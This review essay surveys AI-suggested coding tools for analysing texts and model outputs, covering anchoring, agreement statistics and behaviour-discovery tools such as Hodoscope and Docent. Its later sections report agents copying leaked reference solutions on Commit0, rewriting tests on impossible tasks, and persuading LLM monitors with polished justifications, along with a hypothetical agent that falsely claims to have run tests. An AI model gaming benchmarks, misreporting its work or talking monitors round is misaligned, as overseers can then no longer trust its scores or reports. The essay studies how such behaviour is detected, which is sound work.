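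Suppose a person puts answers 1 and 2 in one group and 3 and 4 in another, while a model groups 1, 2 and 3 and leaves 4 alone. Both coders group 1 with 2 and separate 4 from 1 and from 2, so they agree on three of the six pairs. But the person grouped two pairs and the model three, so we would expect them to share 2 × 3 / 6 = 1 grouped pair by chance. They share exactly one, so the adjusted index is 0.

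The average index between people and GPT-5.4 was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes. For codes, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.85 across questions. The two questions with the most answers, on access to doctoral education and on finances, had the lowest values, 0.44 and 0.35, so weighting by the number of answers lowers the average for codes to about 0.56.

Bergmann and colleagues also report a value of 0.68 "within human coders", which compares each person's codes with the same person's themes. Only one person coded each question, so the study does not measure how well two people would have agreed. This makes it hard to say whether the model's 0.61 is good. The model would be about as close to a person as another person is if two people had reached 0.60, but clearly worse if they had reached 0.85.

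All the human coders said that the model's codes reflected their own and that they would support using the model on more data. This is somewhat reassuring, though they said so after seeing the model's results. The index also doesn't measure the quality of the labels. If two coders grouped the data identically, but one labelled a group "lack of funding" and the other labelled it "problems", the index would still be 1.

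### A blind test of preference

In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) asked four expert evaluators to compare human and machine codes for 24 interview segments. The evaluators chose the better set of codes for each segment without knowing which set was human. The segments came from 15 interviews about the well-being of software engineers, which two researchers had already coded for another study.

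The four evaluators preferred the machine codes in 58 of 95 choices (61%). One evaluator chose them in 20 of 23 cases, and the others in 15, 13 and 10 of 24 each. Without the first evaluator, the share falls to 38 of 72 (53%), so the overall preference depends heavily on one person. All four agreed on only five segments, and they preferred the machine codes in all five.

Martinez Montes and colleagues suggest that evaluators may have preferred the machine codes partly because they were more polished. Evaluators found them concise and well formulated, even where they fitted the speaker's intent less closely. The human codes were often longer and less uniform. In a second round, the evaluators scored machine codes from 1 to 4 on eight criteria. The explanations for choosing a passage averaged highest, at 3.21, and the balance between surface and deeper meaning averaged lowest, at 2.59. Some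 evaluators warned that a strong explanation could make a weak code look better than it was. The students who audited AutoTraceGT's unmatched categories faced the same risk when they read its memos.

Experts can also give higher ratings to codes that match a consensus label less closely. Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues (2025), in *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding*, had three experts rate codes written by people and by six small open models. The reference labels came from groups of three to five coders who had discussed each passage and agreed on a code. Some models came closer to these labels than people did but received lower ratings, while the experts often rated human codes well even when they differed from the labels. However, the experts coded only 15 sentences, and the models were much weaker than current ones.

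Neither measure would be enough to show that a code is valid. An evaluator who compares two labels for one passage can say which describes it better, but would have to look at other passages, including some where the pattern should be absent, to know whether the label names a real pattern. The evaluator also has to choose one set of codes even if both omit the most important point.

### Planted behaviours

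Researchers can avoid many of these problems by putting a known behaviour into a model and checking whether a tool finds it. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, did this with a program that compares two versions of a model. The program produces sentences about how the versions differ, which serve the same purpose as codes. It works in four steps:

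1. It sorts prompts into groups by subject and collects answers from both versions.
2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about the difference.
3. A second language model uses the hypothesis to score new answers by which version they resemble, without knowing their source.
4. The program keeps the hypothesis if the scores separate the two versions reliably. The statistical test allows for the number of hypotheses tried.

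Pope and colleagues planted a behaviour by instructing one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt a persona and giving the other copy no such instruction. They used 36 personas, ran the program four times for each, and counted only hypotheses from the 35 groups of prompts about other subjects. An LLM judge, which they had checked against human labels, decided whether each hypothesis described the planted persona.

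At least one hypothesis did so in every run, and on average 65% of the groups led to a correct description. This is stronger evidence than agreement with a human codebook, because the researchers knew what was there and the program had to find it from answers on unrelated subjects.

On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed the statistical test for separating the two versions, but about a third of them did not identify the planted persona. Most of these described a related but less specific trait, so someone who read only one of them could have a statistically sound description of the change and still not know what had caused it. Hypotheses that named the persona separated the versions somewhat better, with an average AUC of 0.96 against 0.90 for the others, but the difference is too small to pick out the correct ones reliably.

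The program should also report few differences when few exist. Pope and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 hypotheses from prompts about personality and values passed. With sentence-completion prompts about people and other subjects, an average of 10 out of 50 passed, and these described vaguer and less accurate answers. The first result suggests that the program rarely reports differences that don't exist. The second shows that whether it finds a side effect depends on the choice of prompts.

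In another test, the researchers changed ten facts in a Llama 3 model by editing its weights. The model's answers to a standard set of yes-or-no questions about personality barely changed. The program found, however, that the edited model often strayed onto the subjects of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits had involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so this shift in topic was probably a side effect of the editing, and a checklist would be unlikely to include it.

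The planted personas were easier to find than many behaviours that matter for safety. Pope and colleagues chose 36 concrete personas from a set of 135, and the persona instruction applied to every answer. Twenty pairs of answers are enough to notice a trait that is nearly always present. But if a behaviour appeared in one answer in a thousand, a sample of 20 answers would include it only about 2% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their method may miss rare failures.

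Researchers could use the same design to test whether a tool finds rare behaviours. They could plant false reports of completed work in, say, 5 of 5,000 transcripts and record how often the tool suggests a code for them. To measure whether the suggestions help people find these reports, they would also need analysts to search the same transcripts with and without the suggestions. Pope and colleagues used language models to write and check the hypotheses, so their test shows what a program can find but not whether an analyst would have missed it.

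## Experiments on people given suggested codes

Several studies compare what people do with and without suggestions. They measure speed, agreement, the number of codes or faults people list, or discovery, which here means noticing something true that people would otherwise have missed.

### A known difference between two sets of outputs: Spotlight

Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, asked people to find differences the researchers already knew about. Their tool, Spotlight, compares two sets of model outputs, for instance from two versions of a prompt. It lists *token patterns*, small groups of words that appear together much more often in one set than the other. A token pattern is cruder than a code because it has no definition, so the analyst has to read the outputs to work out what it means.

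These patterns can reveal surprising behaviour. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and the newer GPT-4o-mini for stories about a Dr. Li, Spotlight returned the pattern "breakfast, oatmeal". This breakfast appeared in 61% of the newer model's stories and none of the older model's, a difference that a researcher would surely not have thought to check for. Another test involved gender, which a researcher might have thought to check. Llama 2 wrote about a female doctor in 360 of 492 stories when the prompt gave no name, but in only 1 of 500 when it named the doctor Smith.

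In each of the user study's two tasks, 50 crowdworkers compared two groups of ten short texts and described any general differences in their own words. The researchers excluded three workers for failing quality checks. One task used descriptions of a Dr. Smith and a Dr. Li, and the difference to find was the doctor's gender. The other used descriptions of a harvest, all generated from the same prompt. The researchers changed the crops in one group to maize and beans, so this was the only real difference. Each person did one task with a hint, such as "maize, beans (more often in group 1)", and the other without. The person who marked the answers did not know who had seen a hint.

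| Result | Without the pattern | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Found the gender difference | under 60% | significantly more (p < 0.05) |
| Found the crop difference | 25% | significantly more (p < 0.01) |
| Reported a false difference between the harvests | 54% | 43% |
| Median time, doctors | 187 seconds | 150 seconds |
| Median time, harvests | 190 seconds | 154 seconds |

The study shows that people can easily miss a simple difference in 20 short texts, and that a correct hint helps them find it. However, every hint was correct, and the one about crops nearly stated the answer. A real tool also misses some differences. In a separate benchmark, the algorithm behind Spotlight did not detect a rise in the share of male doctors from 50% to 60%, although it detected larger shifts. The experiment doesn't show how people would react to a misleading pattern, or whether a list of patterns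 would stop them from looking for anything else.

Many participants saw differences that weren't there, even with the right answer on the screen. The false differences included "hard work", "machinery" and "farm size". The drop from 54% to 43% could easily be chance, because each group had only about two dozen people. Most participants had little technical experience (87% had never programmed), so developers might do better, with or without hints.

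### Fragments of outputs: Evalet

In *EVALET*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a tool whose suggestions look more like codes. The user chooses a criterion, and an LLM judge picks out the relevant fragments of each output and labels their functions. For example, a model explaining T cells to a child might describe them "shooting their special microscopic guns". Evalet could label this "personification" under the criterion of engagement, and "war-related imagery" under age appropriateness. It rates each function as positive or negative, then clusters similar functions from different outputs. Participants compared the process to inductive coding, although it starts from a criterion chosen in advance.

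Ten people who had worked on projects with language models each used Evalet and a comparison version. They reviewed 100 short horror stories with one and 100 advertisements with the other, all written by GPT-4o-mini. The comparison version gave each output an overall score, a written justification and a one-line summary. With each version, participants had 15 minutes to list faults in the outputs and in the judge's evaluations.

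| Average per participant | Evalet | Whole-output version | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found in the judge's evaluations | 3.40 | 2.30 | 0.04 |
| Faults found in the outputs | 2.70 | 3.60 | 0.09 |
| Confidence in being able to fix the output faults (1 to 7) | 5.10 | 3.00 | 0.04 |

The paper's abstract reports that Evalet helped people find 48% more "evaluation misalignments", which are faults in the LLM judge's evaluations. But participants found somewhat fewer faults in the model's own outputs with Evalet, though the difference may be due to chance.

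A likely reason is that people read more with the whole-output version. Many did not trust its scores and went back to the texts, opening about 34 outputs in detail compared with 21 in Evalet. They tended to notice broad problems such as poor coherence. With Evalet, participants said they lost sight of the "bigger picture" but felt that the faults they found were easier to fix. Kim and colleagues had no list of known faults, so the counts don't show which version helped people find the most important ones.

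The study also had no condition in which people worked from the outputs alone. Seven of the ten participants said they used the judge's scores to decide which outputs to open, often choosing those with 0% or 100%, even if they didn't understand the scores. They could therefore miss odd behaviour in outputs with average scores. Evalet's users also can't tell which fragments the judge failed to extract unless they read the whole output. In a separate test, the judge found about 90% of the passages that people had marked as errors.

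Correcting the judge was not always easier with fragments. Participants tried to fix two known problems by revising the criterion or adding examples. On the advertisements, they succeeded in 77% of test cases with Evalet and 73% with the other version. On the horror stories, they succeeded in 25% with Evalet and 38% with the other version. Evalet made them add a whole fragment as an example, even if only one phrase in it was relevant. Only five people did each combination of task and version, so these figures are very rough.

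### Topics in expert interviews: The LLM Effect

Both of these studies used short texts that need no special knowledge. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) gave four policy experts the harder task of finding the topics in long interviews about AI policy in India. Two experts worked without suggestions. The other two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and interviews in which the model had labelled each paragraph. Each expert first made a list alone, and each pair then agreed on a joint list.

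| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Topics on each expert's own list | 14 and 21 | 14 and 12 |
| Topics on both lists | 8 | 6 |
| Topics on the pair's joint list | 27 | 12 |

Much of the difference between 27 and 12 topics comes from how each pair merged its lists. The pair without suggestions apparently kept every topic that either expert had found, since 14 + 21 − 8 = 27. Keeping every topic would have given the other pair 20, but they cut their list to 12. The individual lists differ mainly because one expert found 21 topics. The experts also worked on their own assigned interviews, some of which may have covered more subjects than others.

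The way the experts worked is better evidence of *anchoring*, the influence of a first suggestion on a person's later judgement. The two experts given suggestions mostly grouped or removed the model's topics and seldom added their own. While thinking aloud, they questioned the model's general labels at first but grew more comfortable with them over time, though they still thought some were too broad.

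All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4's list covered 15 of them, some only through a broader or narrower topic. It missed civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. Choi and colleagues suggest the model overlooked these because they were subtle or uncommon. That may be true of transportation, which had 1.8% coverage in the first set of interviews, but civil society advocacy had 16.4%. The experts strongly defended the policing and surveillance topic during the discussion. If all four had started from the model's list, they might not have thought to include it.

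This is the study's best evidence about discovery, because people found topics that experts considered important and the model missed. But the test wasn't independent, because the same experts made the final list and two of them had seen the model's topics. Seeing those topics may also have raised the number that the model appeared to cover.

In the second stage, the experts applied the final list to four new interviews, paragraph by paragraph. Each expert coded one interview with GPT-4's labels visible and another without them. The table gives the precision and recall of the model's labels, treating the experts' labels as correct.

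| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the model's labels | 44.0% | 71.4% |
| Recall of the model's labels | 57.7% | 79.5% |
| Kappa between expert and model | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Words coded per minute | 96.4 | 225.0 |

The sample was only four experts, and the speeds come from three of them because the fourth had interruptions. One expert went from 87 to 330 words a minute, while another went only from 110 to 130. Each expert coded one interview in each condition, so an easier interview could account for some of the gain. The reported p-value for the change in agreement is extremely small, but it was calculated as if the 176 paragraphs in each condition were separate observations, when they came from four people.

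Agreement with the model rose for all four experts, which is consistent with anchoring but does not show that their coding got worse. An expert keeping 20 topics in mind will probably forget some, and a suggestion can be a useful reminder. Parfenova and colleagues also found that human coders tended to overinterpret straightforward sentences, so a plainer suggestion might sometimes improve a code. A researcher could separate reminding from anchoring by including some deliberately wrong suggestions and counting how many people accept them.

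### A larger test of anchoring

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how suggestions affected 410 crowdworkers. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data. The main task used 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each quote, choosing from a fixed list of 20 labels such as "not wanting to get the virus".

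One group saw no suggestions. The others saw a model's labels as plain text, as text with a note that they came from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form. The suggestions didn't save time, although the researchers had expected them to. People averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them. Those with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the extra time. A partial repeat with conversations from Boston found no time saving either.

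People given suggested codes felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did not do significantly better on questions that checked basic understanding (which people failed about 12% of the time overall). Confidence is therefore a poor sign that suggestions have improved someone's coding.

People chose GPT-4's labels much more often when they saw its suggestions. The share of its labels chosen by at least three of the five people was 40% without suggestions and between 81% and 87% with them. The share chosen by all five rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the form already had GPT-4's labels highlighted.

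This could easily change a study's conclusions, in this case about why these New Yorkers chose to be vaccinated. Without suggestions, a majority of coders applied "basing decisions on data" to four quotes, which made it the least common of the personal motivations on the list. With GPT-4's suggestions as text, a majority applied it to 19 quotes, and it tied for second most common.

Suggestions also made the models look more accurate. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from unaided people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For Llama 3.1, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Each model's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the scores rose only because the people's labels were different.

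This problem affects anyone who uses people to check an LLM judge. In *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of public participation in city planning, two authors reviewed labels from Claude models, confirmed or corrected each one, and then reported the agreement between people and the model. The reviewers may well have caught real errors, but some of that agreement could come from having seen the model's answer first.

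*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) used a safer design. One person coded all the survey answers, a second person independently coded a tenth of them, and the model's codes served as a comparison. On that sample, kappa was 0.49 between the two people and 0.55 between a person and the model. These figures are less impressive but easier to interpret. The model also assigned more codes than the person did, and many of the extra ones might have stayed if people had only reviewed its codes.

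A second model may not catch such errors. In the New York data, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's (F1 0.62) better than either model's labels matched those of unaided people. The models may apply some labels similarly to each other but differently from how people understand them.

The main experiment used a fixed list of 20 labels, so it can't show whether suggestions make people overlook a new code. A list that long also leaves plenty of room for disagreement. According to *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), schemes with few categories generally produce high agreement, while results vary widely for codebooks with 10 to 30 codes. Anchoring may therefore be weaker when people answer one clear question, such as whether an agent ran a test. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that it may also be weaker for experts than for crowdworkers, although the four policy experts showed a similar shift.

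### Shared suggestions between coders: CoAIcoder

Analysts who see the same suggestions may also start to code more alike. Gao, Choo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *CoAIcoder* with 32 pairs of people who had no experience of qualitative analysis and received about 15 minutes of training. Each pair coded mock job interviews, discussed their codes to make a codebook, and then applied it to another interview. The suggestions came from a small classifier trained on codes the participants had already entered, not from a large language model.

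The researchers compared four arrangements, with eight pairs in each. In the table, "distinct codes" counts different wordings of the same idea as one code.

| Source of suggestions | Minutes of first coding | Kappa before discussion | Distinct codes before discussion | Distinct codes after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.16 | 14.9 | 6.0 |
| The coder's own earlier codes | 18.1 | 0.16 | 14.0 | 7.9 |
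| Both coders' codes, working in turn | 16.1 | 0.31 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| Both coders' codes, working at once | 17.7 | 0.29 | 10.5 | 6.1 |

Suggestions from a coder's own earlier work made little difference. When the suggestions also drew on the partner's codes, early agreement nearly doubled and the number of distinct codes fell by about a third. This suggests that the shared source, rather than the software itself, reduced variety. A language model that gives every analyst the same list is also a shared source, so agreement between those analysts is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately.

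After discussion, the pairs without suggestions went from nearly 15 codes to six, and the four arrangements no longer differed significantly in variety. Neither agreement when applying the codebook nor total time differed significantly. Suggestions may therefore have saved people from producing codes they would have dropped anyway. But some of the dropped codes may have been valuable, and the study counted codes without testing whether they named something important.

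Participants believed the suggestions came from AI, although many came from their partner. One participant said a high confidence score might lead someone to "subconsciously" include a code they would not otherwise have used. The score measured only how well the passage fitted codes that someone had already entered, not whether the suggested code was good.

### Four ways to build a codebook

Suggestions can also come after a person has made a first codebook. *ChatGPT for Education Research*, by Barany, Nasiar and colleagues, compared this approach with three others on transcripts of online mathematics tutoring. A different researcher built each codebook, using GPT-4 for the first draft, for revision, for both or for neither. A separate pair of coders then applied each codebook and rated it from 1 to 5.

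| First draft | Revision | Minutes to build | Ease of use | Completeness | Average kappa after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 220 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Person | GPT-4 | 245 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4 | Person | 167 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 113 | 3 | 3 | 0.37 |

Barany and colleagues conclude that combining people and GPT-4 works best. The ratings support this, but each codebook had only one developer and two coders, so the choice of people may have affected the results as much as the method did. The pair that reached a kappa of 0.70 also chose to meet more often than the other pairs to discuss their codes, which probably explains much of their advantage.

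The themes are more relevant to discovery. The codebook that a person drafted and GPT-4 revised included all six themes from the fully human one, plus three more: direct instruction, connecting to prior knowledge, and logistics. This is a promising use of suggestions, because the model can fill gaps after the person has formed an independent view. The extra themes may also have appeared because this researcher noticed more than the one who worked alone. The model made up many of the example quotes in its revision, and the researcher had to replace them with real ones.

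Only the fully automatic codebook had the themes "student uncertainty" and "frustration or impatience". The prompt for GPT-4's first draft asked for "instructional methodologies and the sentiment", although the project mainly concerned teaching strategies. That wording may have led GPT-4 to look for feelings, so these themes aren't clearly discoveries that people had missed. Coders also couldn't apply "student uncertainty" consistently. Their kappa was 0.20 at first and −0.01 after discussion, which is no better than chance.

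The theme could still be useful, since a company that sells tutoring software would surely want to know when students are lost. But someone would need to define what uncertainty looks like in a transcript and check whether the passages show it.

### Learning about a whole collection

Researchers can also ask what people know about a collection after using a tool. Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, had 120 online participants answer questions before and after exploring either summaries of US congressional bills or a collection of 2,000 science-fiction story summaries. Llama 3 had written the science-fiction collection around 16 chosen themes, so the researchers knew its themes in advance.

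Each participant used one of four tools, with 15 people for each tool and collection:

- LDA, an older topic model, produces lists of keywords.
- TopicGPT uses a language model to produce named topics with descriptions.
- LLooM produces concepts with inclusion criteria.
- BASS shows a person one document at a time with three suggested labels. The person can accept one, change it or write another, and a classifier then extends the labels to the remaining documents.

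People's answers moved closer to the reference answers with every tool, and automatic measures showed few differences between the tools. However, everyone also had a search box in the second test, and no group used the search box alone. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from searching the documents rather than from the topics.

Other people then compared pairs of answers without knowing which tool the writers had used. For both collections, they preferred the answers written by BASS users. This suggests that people learn more when they review labels alongside the documents than when they get finished topics from a tool. But BASS users also had to read more documents, and the study had no group that read the same documents without suggestions, so the extra reading may explain the result.

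BASS users approved 93% of the suggested labels for the bills and 62% for the science fiction. Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to list likely topics for each collection without showing it any documents. More than 95% of its topics for the bills were on the human-made list, but none of its topics for the science fiction were. The high approval rate for the bills may mean only that the labels were predictable. It is reassuring that people changed or rejected more of the suggestions for the less familiar texts, but this also means the suggestions were less reliable where people needed them most.

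TopicGPT did especially badly on the science fiction, producing only "Science and Technology" and three subtopics. On the bills, 13% of its users copied topic descriptions word for word into their answers. An analyst who copies suggested codes in this way can write a fluent report about a model without learning much about it.

### How far the results apply to model outputs

The seven studies measured different things, so a gain in one can't stand in for a gain in another.

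| Study | Speed | Agreement | Breadth | Finding something true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedderich and colleagues (Spotlight) | yes | no | no | yes, with a correct hint |
| Kim and colleagues (Evalet) | no | no | number of faults | no list of known faults |
| Choi and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | only against the experts' own list |
| Schroeder and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Gao, Choo and colleagues (CoAIcoder) | yes | yes | yes | no |
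| Barany and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Li and colleagues | no | similarity of answers | no | answers to set questions |

Participants in the last study knew what to look for because they were given set questions, which an analyst studying a new model would not have. Spotlight's participants had to notice differences for themselves, but those differences were visible in single words, unlike many important behaviours in agent transcripts. For example, if an agent falsely claims to have tested a change, the suggested code "tests the change" would look right to someone who read only the final message.

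Anchoring probably carries over to the analysis of model outputs, because it appeared with both experts and crowdworkers and with suggestions from different models. Its consequences may be greater there. The policy experts read their interviews whether or not they had suggestions, so they could still notice what GPT-4 had missed. Nobody can read 100,000 transcripts, so suggestions may determine which ones an analyst opens. This can help, as the oatmeal breakfasts show, but if a tool misses a behaviour, the analyst may never see an example of it.

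Rerunning a model with a changed prompt can help an analyst remove a false code that came from a suggestion, but it can't reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to look for. People can reduce the risk of missing such behaviours by doing some coding before they see any suggestions, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

The models in these experiments are also old, and a newer one would probably miss fewer than five of the experts' 20 topics. That might not reduce anchoring, because people may have less reason to question a list that is usually right. More recent comparisons such as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* measure how well a model's codes match a person's, but not how the codes change what the person notices.

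A convincing test would also need more analysts. If 30% of people found a planted behaviour without suggestions and 60% found it with them, researchers would need about 42 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Evalet's study had ten participants and The LLM Effect had four. Researchers can easily recruit 84 crowdworkers to compare short descriptions of a harvest, but it is much harder to find 84 people who can tell from a transcript whether a software agent really ran the tests.

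## Discoveries in benchmarks and deployed systems

Researchers have also used these tools on real benchmarks and chat services. These projects rarely had control groups, but most concerned behaviour that nobody had planted, and in some cases researchers confirmed the finding by fixing the problem and running the test again. The clearest example is a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which most of a software project's code is removed and an agent has to rewrite it.

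### The flaw in Commit0

Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope to compare the actions of 15 models on Commit0. One group of actions was unusually common for MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model. They read some of these actions and found that the agent was obtaining and copying the reference solutions, which the benchmark's setup had left accessible.

OpenHands, which includes Commit0 in its index of coding models, repaired the setup and reran five models. Neubig (2026) published the results in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*.

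| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

Every score is a multiple of one sixteenth, so the test probably had 16 tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 lost five of them and the other four models lost two each. Two runs of the same model can easily differ by two tasks, so the scores are weak evidence about those four. The evidence about MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger, because 163 of its 940 actions (17.3%) were attempts to use the shortcut.

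Neubig attributes the problem to the benchmark's setup, not to the model, so "copies the reference solution" is a safer code than "cheats".

The flaw in Commit0 was new, but people had reported one of the same kind in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, in September 2025. Someone who knew about that report could have checked Commit0 for the same kind of flaw. MiniMax-M2.5's short runtime was another clue. The discovery shows that Hodoscope can lead people to a real problem they had overlooked, but not that they needed Hodoscope to find it.

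### How Hodoscope compares groups

Hodoscope follows the common pattern of summarising and embedding, but it leaves the naming of behaviours to a person.

1. The program divides each transcript into single actions, such as one command and its result.
2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why it probably did it. The prompt tells the model to leave out the names of files and projects, and to describe failed actions as failures.
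3. The program embeds the summaries and places them on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
4. For each group, such as all the actions of one model, the program estimates how densely the actions fill each part of the map. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups.
5. A person opens actions in the areas where a group stands out and decides whether they are a problem.

The density difference for group *g* at point *p* on the map is

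Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ f_h(p)

where f_g(p) is the estimated density of group *g*, K is the number of groups, and the sum runs over every other group *h*. Suppose three models have densities of 0.08, 0.01 and 0.03 at some point. The difference for the first model is 0.08 − (0.01 + 0.03) / 2 = 0.06, so the map shows the area in red when the reviewer selects that model. For the second model it is 0.01 − (0.08 + 0.03) / 2 = −0.045, which appears in blue.

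Hodoscope can miss a behaviour that is equally common in every group, even a serious one. If all three models had a density of 0.08, the difference would be zero for each. Similarly, if every model had copied solutions from Commit0 equally often, the comparison would not have highlighted the copying.

The program can also suggest an order for reading the actions. It scores each unread action by multiplying its density weight by its distance from the nearest action already on the list. The weight rises with the density difference, and the distance keeps the list from filling with near-copies of one action.

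Hodoscope doesn't name themes, so it can't anchor a reviewer on a suggested name. Its summaries could still influence the reviewer because they include a guess at the agent's reason for acting. For example, if a summary described copying as "for understanding the existing design", a reviewer might not look further.

In *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026), Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan say they left the final decision to people because language models were easy to persuade. When an agent gamed a test and gave a sophisticated justification, the model monitoring it often accepted it. They also showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent looked up a reference solution on SWE-bench. The model called it "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after the researchers described the flaw. However, they showed the model only that action, and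 a person who saw nothing else might have made the same mistake.

### How much a reviewer has to read

Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would read, in Hodoscope's suggested order, before reaching the first confirmed case. They used three collections:

- **Commit0:** They looked for copied solutions among the actions of MiniMax-M2.5 and compared them with those of 14 other models.
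- **ImpossibleBench:** An agent can pass these tasks only by cheating. They looked for changes to the tests in GPT-5's runs, and compared these with its runs on the original, solvable tasks.
- **SWE-bench:** They looked for the known flaw in runs by the model iQuest-Coder-V1 and compared them with runs by four other models.

Simple rules identified the clear cases. The ranks in the table are averages over ten trials, each with a random half of the actions.

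| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the target group's actions that are confirmed cases | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Rank of first case, Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With weaker models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| With HDBSCAN instead of density differences | 4 | 20 | 87 |
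| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23. The random ranks are close to the expected values. If 3.3% of actions are confirmed cases, a person reading at random needs to read about 30 actions (1 / 0.033) to reach one. None of these behaviours was very rare, so a patient reader could have found each of them without a tool. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour that occurs in only one run may not form a visible group on the map.

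Removing density difference's comparison between groups hardly changed the ranks on Commit0 and SWE-bench, because the target actions already lay in dense areas of the map. The comparison helped greatly on ImpossibleBench, where confirmed cases were rarest. Choosing actions only for variety, without any density weighting, was worse than reading at random on all three collections.

Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, perhaps because raw commands cluster by project instead of purpose. Replacing the summarising and embedding models with weaker ones from 2024 made little difference, which suggests the design matters more than the particular models. HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that StringSight uses, did worse even though the researchers used the correct answers to choose its settings.

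The test assumes that a reviewer recognises a case on sight. On SWE-bench, an average of 1.3 of the first 20 suggested actions were confirmed cases, so a reviewer could easily miss one. A reviewer also wouldn't know in advance which group to inspect, and reading the first four actions for each of the 15 models on Commit0 would mean reading 60. The researchers say each discovery took them less than ten minutes and no more than 12 actions, but they had built the tool, and two of the three collections were already known to contain the behaviour. Nobody has yet measured how other reviewers would do.

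Zhong and colleagues also tested whether their discoveries could improve an LLM judge. They chose six actions from the ImpossibleBench clusters and added them to the judge's prompt as examples of cheating. The examples helped two older models, raising GPT-4o-mini's ROC AUC from 0.62 to 0.68, but they made GPT-5.4-mini, a much better judge, worse. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of the cheating without the examples and 58% with them. The researchers suggest that the examples may have anchored the model on particular tricks, much as suggested codes can anchor people.

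### Missing software in InterCode: Docent

An earlier tool, Docent, helped find a flaw that made scores on the InterCode benchmark too low, unlike the flaw in Commit0, which made scores too high. Evaluators have used InterCode's tasks to assess the risk of AI-assisted hacking. The research lab Transluce released Docent in March 2025 and tried it on InterCode, where it showed that agents were trying to use software packages missing from their environment. After Transluce added the packages, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 68.6% to 78%, a reduction of about 30% in its failures.

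The case is a good example of a code that leads to a test, though it is mainly of historical interest now that GPT-4o is an old model. "Calls a missing package" suggests a specific repair, and a new run shows whether the repair helps. A developer could probably have found many of these failures by searching the logs for error messages. Docent also found that GPT-4o began to write nonsense about "chestnut facts" after failing a task repeatedly, and it would have been harder to think of a search for that.

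Docent has since expanded considerably, and Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* describes it as a platform for analysing the behaviour of agents. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains that a user asks a coding agent a question, such as why a model fails on a benchmark, and the coding agent writes a program that answers it in steps. Some steps query a database, for example to select failed runs or average the scores. In others, a language model reads transcripts or the results of earlier steps.

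In one sample plan, a model summarises the mistakes in each of 100 selected transcripts. A second model then sorts all the summaries together into five to ten categories. Users can have each category subdivided until a developer can see what to fix. They can also open the transcripts behind a result, turn a category into a rubric for an LLM judge, and measure how common the behaviour is.

Transluce warns in its documentation that a model asked to compare two transcripts may "generate a difference even if that difference is not valid". It recommends that users have the model measure something in each transcript separately, such as the time an agent spends exploring files, and then look at the results themselves. It describes direct comparisons as a way to propose hypotheses, not to validate them.

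Other parts of the documentation are less suited to discovery. The sample prompts are written to find common failures, so a dangerous behaviour that occurs in only two transcripts may not appear in the report. In the prompts that Transluce suggests for investigating failures, the user also tells the agent to accept its own reading plan, so nobody checks the questions before the models start reading. The plan remains available afterwards.

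### Experts with reports: Insights Generator

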